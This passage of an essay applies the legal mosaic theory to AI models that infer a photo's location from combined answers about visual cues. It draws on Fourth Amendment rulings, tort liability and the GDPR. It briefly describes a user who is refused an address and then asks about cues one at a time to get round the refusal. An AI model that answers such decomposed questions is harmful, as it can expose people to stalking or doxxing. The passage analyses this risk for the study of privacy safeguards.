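Answers that separately reveal nothing about a photo's location can reveal it when combined. Suppose a photo is equally likely to come from either of two countries. In the first, half the photos show both a certain kind of license plate and a certain plant, and the rest show neither. In the second, half show only the plate and half show only the plant. Learning about the plate alone leaves the odds even, and so does learning about the plant alone, but both answers together identify the country. In real photos, each cue usually reveals a little about the location by itself, which further weakens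 the premise that separate answers reveal nothing.

Sentelle was writing about legal expectations, however, and a court could accept the arithmetic but still decide that people have no right to stop others from combining public facts. The Supreme Court has moved away from that position for location tracking. When it reviewed *Maynard* as *United States v. Jones* in 2012, the majority relied on police having physically attached a device to the car, but five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that supported some form of the mosaic theory. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, considered long-term GPS monitoring a search, but not short-term monitoring. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that reveals things like their politics, religion and sexual habits, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What’s the Status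 of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012).

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a week of a suspect's phone location records. It reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, partly because following someone for long used to be "difficult and costly" and therefore rare. This also supports the reply about effort, since the Court treated easier, cheaper surveillance as a change in how much privacy people have.

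### Where a mosaic begins

Kerr (2012), the theory's best-known critic, thinks courts can't apply it coherently. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* lists questions they would have to answer, including how long surveillance must last, which methods count, and whether to group observations by different officers or from separate investigations. Kerr argues that the technology would be obsolete by the time judges settled these questions. He also fears that the theory would discourage legislators from passing privacy laws.

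Each of these questions has a counterpart for photos. A provider would have to decide how many cue answers are too many, whether a question about a plant counts as much as one about a sign, and whether to combine questions from different accounts or months. A confidence limit, like the 70% in the five-country example, is definite, but someone still has to choose the number.

Courts did have trouble drawing the line. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) notes that lower courts split over whether to accept the theory at all. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, Bellovin (2014) describes a paper he wrote with three colleagues that uses machine learning to look for the point at which a mosaic forms. Kerr criticized that work too. A statistical method might show when the data reveal something new, but how much the police may learn without a warrant is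 a legal judgment.

In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court avoided the problem by protecting even short records. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant to narrow 19 anonymous phone users to nine, then to three whose names Google supplied. The government argued that obtaining so little data, covering two hours at most, wasn't a search. The Court disagreed, holding that the protection doesn't depend on the amount of information. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary from the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice, since there is little need to add up observations if two hours' worth is already enough to count as a search.

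The result resembles Kerr's recommendation to treat certain steps as always a search and stop adding them up. The equivalent for photos is a rule that protects a picture of a private home starting with the first question. But phone records show where someone was, so they correspond to a request for a photo's location. *Chatrie* gives little help with facts that reveal a location only when combined, which are the hard case for cue questions.

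### What a provider answers for

All of these cases concern the state. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that answers a customer's question, and in *Carpenter* the intrusion was the police obtaining the records, not the phone companies collecting them. The mosaic theory therefore undermines the first premise of the responsibility argument but largely doesn't affect the second. It also gives the provider some support, because the courts held the party that combined the facts responsible.

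The second premise also has problems. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an online investigation firm sold a man the address where a young woman worked, and he went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that such a firm must take reasonable care before giving a client someone's personal information, because stalking is a foreseeable risk. The firm could have been careless even though the killer was guilty. Responsibility can be shared, so the argument doesn't justify the word "alone" in its conclusion.

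But the firm had sold an address, so the case doesn't easily extend to a model that names the species of a tree. Whether the provider could foresee the harm seems a better guide to its responsibility than whether the model states the location. If a user asks for the address of a house, is refused and then asks about the hedge, the provider has some reason to suspect that the user is still trying to find the house. It has almost no reason to suspect this when a new user asks the same question about a photo of a hedge. A rule that judges each request separately can't distinguish these cases, so a provider that uses one has partly chosen not to know which it is dealing with. It may have a good reason, since storing every user's questions about photos is also a privacy risk.

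### Inferred locations in European law

European data protection law binds companies and doesn't exempt inferred information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and its definition of profiling includes the automated use of personal data to predict someone's location or movements. If a photo shows an identifiable woman at her front door, a model's guess at her address is therefore likely to be personal data, even if the guess is wrong. The EU's top court held in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. In 2022, it held that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts get the stricter protection given to such facts, which could matter for a photo taken at a clinic or a mosque.

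Other European rules define location more narrowly. The ePrivacy Directive, which governs electronic communications, defines location data by the position of a user's device, so a guess based on a tree in a photo doesn't qualify.

Answers about single visual details are harder to classify under the GDPR. According to *Nowak*, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The species of a tree beside a public road normally relates to nobody, but the species of a tree in the woman's garden might relate to her if someone asks about it in order to find her. The provider usually can't tell that this is the purpose.

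Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. A photo of an empty garden that nobody could realistically have traced to its owner ten years ago may therefore become personal data as models improve.

The GDPR may also apply to the provider when it doesn't apply to the person asking the questions. It exempts purely personal or household activities, such as sorting family photos, but not companies that supply the means for them. If it does apply, the provider would need a legal basis for inferring the location. The woman at the door would have rights over the result, though she would probably never learn that it exists.

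In its February 2026 report, Privacy International says that gaps in accountability for these models need urgent attention, and calls for harmonized approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance. The report comes from the same UK-funded project as the study by Grainge and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence of the danger. The harms Privacy International names, such as covert surveillance, doxxing and discriminatory policing, can follow however someone obtained the location. Its proposals could therefore cover questions about visual cues if the risk assessments measured what a person can infer from a model's answers. An assessment that counted only the locations a model states would miss the case of the roadside photo.
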